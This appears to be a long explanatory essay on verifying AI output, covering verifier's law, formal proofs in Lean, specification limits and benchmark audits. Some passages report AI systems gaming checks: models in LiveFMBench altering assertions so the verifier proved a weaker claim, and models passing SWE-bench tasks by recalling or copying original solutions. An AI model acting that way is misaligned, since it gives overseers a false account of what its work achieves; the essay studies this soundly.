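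Suppose a hospital needs a monthly rota for 200 nurses. A planner would charge £600, and an AI system charges £20. Checking that every shift has enough staff and that nobody works two shifts in a row costs £5, and the hospital would pay up to £100 for that check. Because the AI system is cheaper than the planner and the check costs less than the hospital would pay, the hospital can use the AI system's rota without anyone explaining how to make one. Now suppose the hospital wants to know where to build a new wing. The AI system's proposal is just as cheap, but it may take ten years to find out whether the site was a good choice.

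In the model, the cost of verification is proportional to the delay before the result is known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can foresee some of the consequences, but her wages may rise faster than her efficiency.

Catalini and colleagues contrast "easy" with "shaky" verification. In easy cases, such as their examples of mathematical proofs and protein folding, checking a result takes much less work than fully understanding it. In shaky cases, people use what they can produce before they can check it. Their examples are the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash, and thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

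Proofs fit the first description well. Protein folding fits less well, because confirming a predicted structure usually takes laboratory work that can last months. Biologists rely on such predictions largely because earlier ones matched structures that laboratories had already determined. That track record is a good reason to trust a new prediction, but it doesn't provide a quick way to check one.

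The argument also shifts the work of specification more than it removes it, because someone still has to decide what the rota must satisfy. If nobody mentions that two nurses are married and take turns looking after their children, the £5 check will pass a rota that puts them both on nights.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI when it is cheap, even if verifying its work is too expensive, unless they have to pay for the harm it causes. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since both may miss the same errors. Lu and colleagues' results support that warning, as they found that models more readily accept wrong answers that resemble their own.

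Training and deployment need different amounts of checking. An architect's client can easily spare an hour to review a drawing of a house, but reviewing a million drawings to train a model would take a million hours. A task can therefore meet the economists' condition and still be a poor candidate for RLVR.

### Testing the law on mathematics

Mathematics offers the best evidence for verifier's law. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, and a program can check the final answers. When the benchmark launched in 2024, Epoch AI reported that the models of the time solved less than 2 percent of it. Epoch later added a harder group, Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI, puts the best Tier 4 score at about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's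 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected errors in the benchmark and the tier went from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible correction explains a rise of that size.

A harder test came in the same month. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, selected 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt at every selected problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. The other four models solved none.

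Checking wasn't the obstacle, because each model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A program called Comparator then tested each submission in isolation. It accepted a submission only if it proved exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, relied on no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and passed a fresh check by Lean's core (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). So a model couldn't pass by proving a similar theorem or redefining a term.

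These problems have four of Wei's five properties but lack a continuous reward, because Comparator rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense. A system that almost never succeeds gets no guidance from such a check, for the same reason that GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts fail. In AlphaEvolve's hexagon problem, by contrast, the system can nearly always find a better arrangement.

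The result probably understates the models' ability in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used.

The budget mattered too. In further attempts with more money and different set-ups, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, for over $220,000 in total. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, many in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The two solutions out of 68 fairly measured what $300 could buy in September, but they didn't indicate well how soon the others would be solved.

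This counts against the law if the law means that problems whose answers are easy to check will be solved quickly. But Wei's wording covers only tasks that are "possible to solve" and sets no date, so any failure so far can be explained by saying that too little time has passed or that the problem has no solution. Elsewhere in the essay, he does predict that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. That prediction could turn out false, but the Erdős problems don't test it because they lack the fifth property.

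### Benchmarks that are easy to mark

Wei offers as support for his law that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has his first four properties, and that one without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens the support considerably. If researchers mostly measure progress on tasks they can mark cheaply, they will mostly observe progress on such tasks, whatever is happening elsewhere. (A town that installs speed cameras only on its main road will record most of its speeding there.)

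Benchmarks tend to use problems that a program can check because grading other answers takes so much expert work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another mathematics project, First Proof, which accepts proofs in ordinary prose. Its second round used thirty expert referees to grade 39 submissions, and the organisers would have to repeat the exercise for every new system. Even in mathematics, they say, the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that a simple program could test. Earlier benchmarks of open problems had to leave out the ones that ask for a proof.

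Announcements add a further bias. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes and not its failures, so readers learn how many problems the systems solved but not how many they tried. Epoch avoided this by reporting the results for all 68 problems in its run. An earlier project ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine.

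A proper test of the law would compare progress on checkable and uncheckable tasks after similar effort. *R2-Write* (2026) comes a little closer to this by comparing reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with versions that answer directly. Long reasoning improved scores on two writing benchmarks, but much less than on two mathematics benchmarks. This fits the law, although points on a writing scale and a maths test don't measure the same thing.

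### Does training on checkable tasks help with the rest?

Most of what people ask AI systems to do can't be checked against a known answer. If practice in mathematics also made models better at writing, advice and planning, the lack of a check in those areas would matter less. Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about whether it does, depending on which models they started from.

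In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. This is a "base" model, which hadn't yet gone through the further training that turns such models into assistants. Its score on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Its programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, and its score on a set of healthcare exam questions rose from 37.6 to 40.2. Its score on an instruction-following test barely changed, from 69.2 to 70.0.

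The leap in planning is less impressive than it looks. When Huan and colleagues trained the same model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the maths problems, its planning score reached 68.6, so the gain didn't depend on RLVR. Imitation damaged other abilities, however, cutting the instruction-following score to 42.3. ACPBench's questions also have definite right answers, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle open-ended planning, such as organising a wedding.

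*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported more pessimistic findings. It compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose 2.87 percentage points in the areas the training covered and fell 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, with eight of the 18 getting worse even in the areas their training covered and six improving outside them. The models also differed in many ways besides their training data.

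Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, training three copies of a small model on 40,000 questions each, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in other fields. Training on mathematics helped with programming. Neither mathematics nor programming training helped with legal, medical and financial questions, and programming training made the model significantly worse at them. The researchers attribute this to a step-by-step structure that mathematics and code share and the other fields lack. The copy trained on other fields improved at mathematics but got worse at questions like those it had practised, which is harder to explain.

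The small model in this experiment had already learned to reason by imitating a much stronger one, whereas Huan and colleagues began with a base model. A base model has more to gain from any training that teaches it to work through a question and finish with an answer, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Neither study provides much evidence about advice, because even the legal and medical questions had right answers.

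Yin and colleagues tested open-ended conversation. Working mainly with a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, they varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately, using 5,000 questions each time. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's answer to one from a fixed baseline model. MATH500 is a mathematics test.

| Training questions | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
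|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with checked answers made the model much better at conversation, so the gain does spread, but the model remained far behind one trained on conversation. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, didn't close the gap either, scoring only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The gap persisted when Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, so longer or more heavily formatted answers don't fully explain it. But the judge and the reward model may both favor qualities that people don't, and a preference for an answer is only weak evidence that following it would help anyone.

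The last row does not fit verifier's law well. Training on conversation, without answer keys, improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences may recognise some correct reasoning. If so, a rule-based check isn't essential for progress on problems of moderate difficulty. On the hardest competition problems, training with the answer check still scored slightly higher, 14.3 against 11.7, and the gap would probably grow on problems too difficult for a reward model to judge.

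Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, reported that models trained to reason about mathematics did worse at everyday requests than ordinary assistants. That is compatible with Yin and colleagues' result, since their comparison was with a base model, which is much weaker than an ordinary assistant. Some of the models Bhaskar, Ye and Chen compared had also learned by imitation, so the worse performance can't be attributed to RLVR alone.

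Developers who want similar gains on tasks whose answers are harder to check can change the reward. *RLPR* (2025) rewards a model according to how probable a reference answer is after its reasoning, and other methods use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models on 7,500 real user requests, keeping the long reasoning of RLVR but scoring the final response with a reward model. They compared each model with one trained the same way without the reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning raised the score on WildBench, a test of everyday requests, from 42.0 to 50.4. The creative writing score hardly changed, from 83.6 to 84.3, and in a version that started from the Llama base model it fell from 84.2 to 80.9.

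## What does a formal specification guarantee, and what does it leave out?

An answer key covers one question and a set of tests covers the inputs its author thought of, but a proof can cover every input. If someone specifies in a formal language what a program must do, a computer can check a proof that the program always does it. No other automatic check gives more certainty, but the certainty extends only to what the specification requires.

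### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose a company needs a program that sorts lists of whole numbers. A precondition is what must be true before the program runs, here that the input is a finite list of whole numbers. A postcondition is what must be true when the program finishes. The obvious postcondition is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it.

If a specification requires only that the output be a list of numbers in ascending order, a program can satisfy it by ignoring its input and always returning 1, 2, 3. An empty list also satisfies it, because it contains nothing out of order. Adding a requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring equally often in both, fixes this. Each input then has exactly one acceptable output.

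Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, says a common mistake is forgetting to specify that a sorting program's output must be a rearrangement of its input. He recommends adding an example to the specification, such as 3, 1, 2 becoming 1, 2, 3, and argues that a single example is enough to tell a language model what the programmer wants. It probably is, but a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 could still be proved to meet the specification, because it matches the example and its output is always in order.

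In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for such claims. In its usual modern form, a Hoare triple is

{P} C {Q},

where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. It means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. A program that runs forever therefore satisfies every triple, since it never produces a wrong output. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish.

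Suppose a program sorts a list of n numbers by repeatedly picking the smallest. Let k be the number of entries it has put in place, starting at 0. In each round, the program finds the smallest remaining entry, swaps it into position k + 1, and adds 1 to k. It stops when k = n. The proof that the program sorts correctly depends on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true from one round to the next. The invariant here is that the first k entries are in order, none of them is larger than any later entry, and the whole list is a rearrangement of the original.

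Before the first round, k is 0 and the list is unchanged, so the invariant holds. Each round preserves it, because the number that moves into position k + 1 is at least as large as those before it and no larger than those after it, and the swap only rearranges the list. When k reaches n, the invariant covers the whole list, which gives the postcondition. Since k rises by 1 each round, the program stops after n rounds, so it is totally correct.

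The specification still doesn't limit running time or side effects. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would satisfy it, even though 20 different numbers can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A program that sorts the list and also emails it to a competitor would satisfy it too. Marron describes a similar gap in his specification for a payment function. It requires the amount to be positive and within the user's limit, unless the user has approved a larger payment, and it restricts which accounts the function can touch, but it would still allow the function to pay the same bill twice.

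### What the proof assumes

The proof about the sorting program applies to a mathematical description of the program. To conclude that a particular computer will sort a particular list, one must also assume that the compiler translates the program into machine instructions correctly, that the processor carries out those instructions as its manual describes, that the computer has enough memory, and that no other program changes the list in the meantime. If a computer checked the proof, the checking software must also be correct.

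These assumptions can fail in ordinary use. Binary search looks for an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding half. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* presented a version with an argument for its correctness. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written a similar version for the Java programming language, reported that both could fail on lists of more than about a billion entries. To find the middle, the program adds two positions and halves the result. In mathematics the sum of two positive numbers is always positive, but a computer that stores numbers in 32 bits can produce a negative result when the sum is too large to fit.

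### The dispute over program proofs

Hoare hoped that one day people would prove the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked this hope in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Nobody will do this for a proof about a large program, they argued, because it is long and dull. They also pointed out that a program begins as somebody's informal wish, so the step from that wish to the formal specification has to be informal, however rigorous the later steps are.

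Their point about readers is much weaker now. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) explains that proof assistants such as Lean automatically check a proof against the statement of the theorem. People still have to read the statement, but they can leave a dull proof to the computer. The point about the informal step still holds, because no checker can compare a specification with what someone wanted but never wrote down.

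Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues that every program works with a model of some part of the world, and that a model leaves most things out. A proof can show that the program fits the specification, but both depend on the same model, so the proof can't show that the model fits the world. Smith's example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented this if the people who wrote the specification had forgotten about the moon.

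In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished a program as a text from a program running on a physical machine. One can prove theorems about an abstract machine because rules define everything it does. Whether a physical chip follows those rules can only be tested by observation, which never settles the question conclusively. The article drew furious letters from computer scientists, some of whom complained that nobody in the field had claimed to prove anything about physical chips.

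Fetzer's distinction is correct, but it applies to all engineering. An engineer who calculates that a beam will hold a roof also relies on the steel being as strong as the supplier claims, and the calculation is still worth doing. A buyer needs to know how many faults remain in a program after someone has proved it correct, and where they are.

### Two verified systems

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and his colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program prescribes. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah reported tests of many compilers on random C programs. Every compiler, including the most widely used ones, sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In CompCert they found such errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover. After Leroy's team fixed these, the Utah researchers found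 no more in tests that used years of processor time.

They did find a different kind of fault, in which CompCert sometimes generated a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the space provided. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof couldn't reveal the mistake. The assembler, a separate program, detected it.

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia announced a proof that the C code of seL4, the small central part of an operating system, does what an abstract specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler but not the hardware. Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in 2018, let programs on many processors read memory that the hardware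 should have kept private. A proof that relies on the hardware to protect memory can't rule out such a leak.

So the faults were where Smith and Fetzer would have looked, in unproved parts and in models that left something out. But the random tests found far fewer faults in CompCert than in other compilers. The main obstacle to wider use of formal verification has been cost. Yang and colleagues say it has historically been too expensive for all but the most safety-critical systems, and they expect AI to make it cheaper.

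### Which limits are theorems?

Jilk (2016) proves in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that no general procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it will always meet a given standard of behavior. The agents in the proof alternately act and receive new information, and the standard sorts every possible history of actions and information into good and bad. The standard must forbid something and always leave the agent a permissible action. The result follows from Rice's theorem, which also ruled out the teacher's perfect marking program.

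Developers can still prove that one particular agent meets the standard. Jilk's easiest case is an agent that never does anything, which resembles the sorting program that returns an empty list. For a capable agent, developers would have to redo a difficult proof after every code change. If the agent learns, the proof would also have to cover everything the agent might learn from.

Jilk also describes a less demanding arrangement, in which a separate program checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any that would break the standard. This avoids the theorem because the program checks one action at a time instead of predicting all of them. But it works only if a computer can apply the standard. Jilk argues that no computer can do so if the agent may build successors, because an action would then be permissible only if any agents it created always behaved well. The developers could require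 every successor to use the same blocking program, though this would restrict the kinds of successor the agent could build.

Jilk goes further about outcomes in the physical world, calling attempts at validation "futile". That seems right only if validation has to produce certainty. Engineers validate aircraft and doctors validate medicines without it. Jilk mainly objects to claims of certainty, since he wants people to stop using words such as "guarantee" and "prove" about the safety of general AI.

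*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes practical obstacles to formal verification, which requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant features of the environment. If the engineers instead let the model include anything that might conceivably happen, the verifier will raise too many false alarms to be useful. The car's object recogniser also needs a property to satisfy, but nobody knows how to define mathematically what makes an image an image of a person.

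Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This property is easy to state without mentioning the recogniser. They would also have the car monitor the assumptions on which its guarantee depends. This makes the task easier, but it brings back familiar problems. A car that never moves satisfies the property. And since the car measures distance with its sensors, it can hit a cyclist they missed without detecting a violation.

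*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives two reasons why some tasks resist specification altogether. The first is length. The paper cites a conjecture that for many tasks no formal specification would fit in under a million lines of code. Its example is the European Union's AI Act, which is 144 pages long and still neither formal nor, according to its critics, complete. The second reason is that people want different things, for example from content moderation, and may not even know their own preferences.

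Their definition of length needs to change because they define a formal specification as a program that decides whether any other program meets the specification. By Rice's theorem, no such program exists even for sorting, although the requirements for sorting fit on one line. Measuring the length of the requirements themselves makes more sense. The conjecture is plausible on that measure too, but nobody has proved it for a task such as drafting emails.

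For contested tasks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying how to decide. No society has written down the correct punishment for every crime, but constitutions set out how to make and change the laws on punishment. One of their examples is WeBuildAI, a system for allocating donated food in which donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity all have some voting power. An auditor could verify that the system counted the votes correctly, but would need other evidence to find out whether the food went to the people who needed it most.

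| Limit | Status | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure can judge every possible agent | Theorem | Prove one agent correct, or check each action |
| A standard that covers successors may be undecidable | Jilk's argument from a theorem | Restrict the successors |
| A proof can't show that its model fits the world | Philosophical argument | Test the system and monitor the assumptions |
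| Nobody can list everything a car may meet | Practical | Specify the behaviour of the whole car |
| Some specifications would be too long to write | Conjecture | Specify the most important parts |
| People disagree about what they want | Social and political | Agree on a procedure for deciding |

### How well do language models write specifications?

If AI systems could write specifications, the practical limits would matter less. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight language models on 630 C programs. Each program contains at least one assertion, a claim that something is true at a certain point in the program, for example that every entry in a list is zero. The model has to add any preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants needed to prove the assertion. The verification tool Frama-C then tries to complete the proof.

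Xu and colleagues took 270 of the programs from older collections, which the models may have seen in training, and 360 from a 2025 verification competition. Nine of the fifteen models answered directly and six wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows the average percentage of programs on which a model succeeded at least once in the given number of attempts.

| Type of model | Attempts | Older programs | 2025 programs |
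|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 1 | 17.9 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning first | 1 | 30.8 | 10.2 |
| Answering directly | 32 | 44.5 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning first | 32 | 84.0 | 38.2 |

The lower scores on the 2025 programs may mean that the models had memorised some of the older ones, but the newer programs are also more complex. Feedback from the verification tool helped a great deal. When DeepSeek-V3.2 could use it to revise its work over five rounds, it succeeded on 79 percent of the older programs and 57.5 percent of the newer ones.

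These figures exclude answers in which the model had altered the program or the assertion. Excluding them lowered success rates by about a fifth on average. Llama-3.3-70B's score for a single attempt at the 2025 programs fell from 3.56 percent to 0.25 percent. In one case, a model that had to prove every entry in a list was zero changed the assertion to allow a 1 in positions beyond about 16 million. The list had fewer than 100,000 entries, so the change made no difference, but Frama-C had verified the model's assertion instead of the original.

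The benchmark therefore measures how well models support a claim that somebody else has chosen. It doesn't test whether they could have chosen the right claim themselves, which in the sorting example would mean remembering to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. The models tested are also weaker than the best systems of 2026.

### Formal statements that miss their source

Mathematicians who use Lean have to choose the right formal claim whenever they translate a conjecture from prose. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which began as a project at Google DeepMind, collects 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. It tests AI systems mainly on proving the statements and doesn't score them on translation. But its maintainers check the statements against their sources and have fixed 291 "misformalizations", formal statements that don't faithfully capture the intended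 mathematics.

They sort these by where the error arose. Sometimes the original was accurate and explicit, and the translator got it wrong. Sometimes the original left out a detail that human readers would fill in, and sometimes its author wrote something other than what they meant. At least 83 percent of the fixes corrected translation errors. The number of fixes doesn't give an error rate for the collection, because nobody knows how many errors remain.

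The original statement of Erdős Problem 978 left out some conditions. It asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values f(n) that are (k−2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. For some polynomials, one such prime power divides every value, so the answer is trivially no. Repeated attempts to formalise the problem led mathematicians to exclude these polynomials, along with the cases in which k is 3 or less or a power of two.

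To find such mistakes, the maintainers review each statement, prove simple facts about the definitions it uses, and let AI systems try to prove or disprove the statements in the collection. They mostly find misformalisations when they inspect the results, so an unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to recheck its formal statement.

The first formal proof for Erdős Problem 728 may not have solved the problem Erdős intended. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced the proof on 4 January 2026. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had written it in Lean, based on an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem as posted online was vague, and the proof settled one reading of it, but nobody could tell whether Erdős, who died in 1996, had intended that reading. After a further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal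 proof on 6 January, and people then accepted that AI had fully resolved the problem. Checking the first proof in Lean could not have revealed the doubt about it, because the doubt was about what Erdős had meant.

The formal statement of Problem 124 in *Formal Conjectures* contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which could have made the problem easier than the real one. Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the proof holds without that hypothesis.

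*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a larger sample from Google DeepMind, whose reviewers graded 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems and judged only 6.5 percent of them "meaningfully correct". The paper presents complete Lean proofs as the way to fix this problem. Lean would reject solutions with incorrect reasoning, but it would still accept a valid solution to a misread problem.

It helps if people with no stake in a proof write the formal statement before the proof exists. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, its Lean proof used the statement that *Formal Conjectures* had already published, with only technical changes. Anyone can also read that statement to see what OpenAI claimed. The proof concerns fluids subject to an external force and establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem.

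### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI planned to add more. The company warned that results without a formalisation could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

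Lean is good at catching mistakes of this kind, sometimes after other reviewers have missed them. For example, several AI reviews had found nothing wrong with the arguments in *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper. When GPT-5.6-Sol began translating the paper into Lean, gaps in two of the cases emerged within a day, and the model repaired them.

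A reader of a formalised manuscript still has to check that the Lean proof is complete, because Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with "sorry" and carry on. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) examines a partial proof of an olympiad problem in which some results are fully verified and others rest on these placeholders. The reader also has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the theorem that the manuscript announces.

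People who know the literature have to judge whether a result is new. Scientific American reported that when mathematicians examined an earlier result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's announcement hadn't mentioned this. The result was still true, but it was less original than it had seemed, and other people deserved some of the credit.

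A Lean proof also provides no evidence of how a model found the result. OpenAI said a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results.

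Engadget also says that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI confirmed the results. But Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that mathematicians can't use. It also asked for money to help researchers understand the results, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences for this.

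Understanding a proof can take work even when nobody doubts it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle then formalised. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only after Lean had accepted the formal version, which confused them because the theorem was apparently proved. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to discover that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

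## How often do automatic checks accept bad work or reject good work?

A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, but most automatic checks are less reliable. How much to trust a pass depends on the check's error rates and on how often the submitted work is right.

Passing the same test is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the task is harder, because fewer of the programs written for it are correct. For example, a test might pass 95 percent of correct programs and 10 percent of wrong ones. If a model writes 1,000 programs for a fairly hard task and 200 are correct, the test passes 190 of these and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 70 percent of the programs that pass are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 programs are correct on a harder task, the test passes 19 of these and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so about 16 percent of the programs that pass are correct.

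In general, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the share of correct attempts that pass, and b the share of wrong attempts that pass. Then

share of passing attempts that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

When few programs are correct, false acceptances matter far more than false rejections. On the harder task, 16 percent of the programs that pass the test are correct. Eliminating false rejections would raise that share only to 17 percent, whereas cutting the false acceptance rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 66 percent. For the share to reach 90 percent, the test could accept only about one in 460 wrong programs.

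A system that keeps writing programs for the harder task until one passes the test will need eight or nine attempts on average, and the program that passes will still be wrong 84 percent of the time. Repeating Freivalds' check makes it more reliable because each run uses new random choices, but rerunning an ordinary test on the same program usually produces the same error.

The errors also distort scores. On the harder task, the model passes 11.7 percent of the time, nearly six times its true success rate. But a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores only 86.5 percent, and a perfect one scores 95. With these error rates, false acceptances outnumber false rejections for any model that is right less than two-thirds of the time, so its score is too high. Above that rate, false rejections are more common and the score is too low.

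### Audits of three benchmarks

Measuring a real test's error rates requires comparing its results with careful human judgement. Several organisations have recently done this for benchmarks that developers had treated as well posed.

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, uses problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

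OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI picked the problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs, to find out whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). So at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark was flawed, and perhaps more, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

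Reviewing the problems a model failed is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad work, because a test that is too lenient produces few failures to review.

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that nobody had asked for. One of these came from a change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematics library. The problem description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

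A model can pass a test that checks for unstated details if it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly request. An engineer who solved the problem another way would have failed the test. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so the release notes were probably in its training data.

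OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. Only those 286 were reviewed further. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. These counts are 27 and 34 percent of the 731 tasks, so OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

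The best models were scoring 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro by then, so they must have passed many of the roughly 30 percent of tasks that were broken. Some of those tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past changes.

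OpenAI has some interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests, so an outsider's similar conclusion is useful. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it doesn't count tests that are too lenient.

FrontierMath used a simpler check, a program that compares the model's answer with a stored one. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them and that a human review would follow. Epoch AI released the new version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350.

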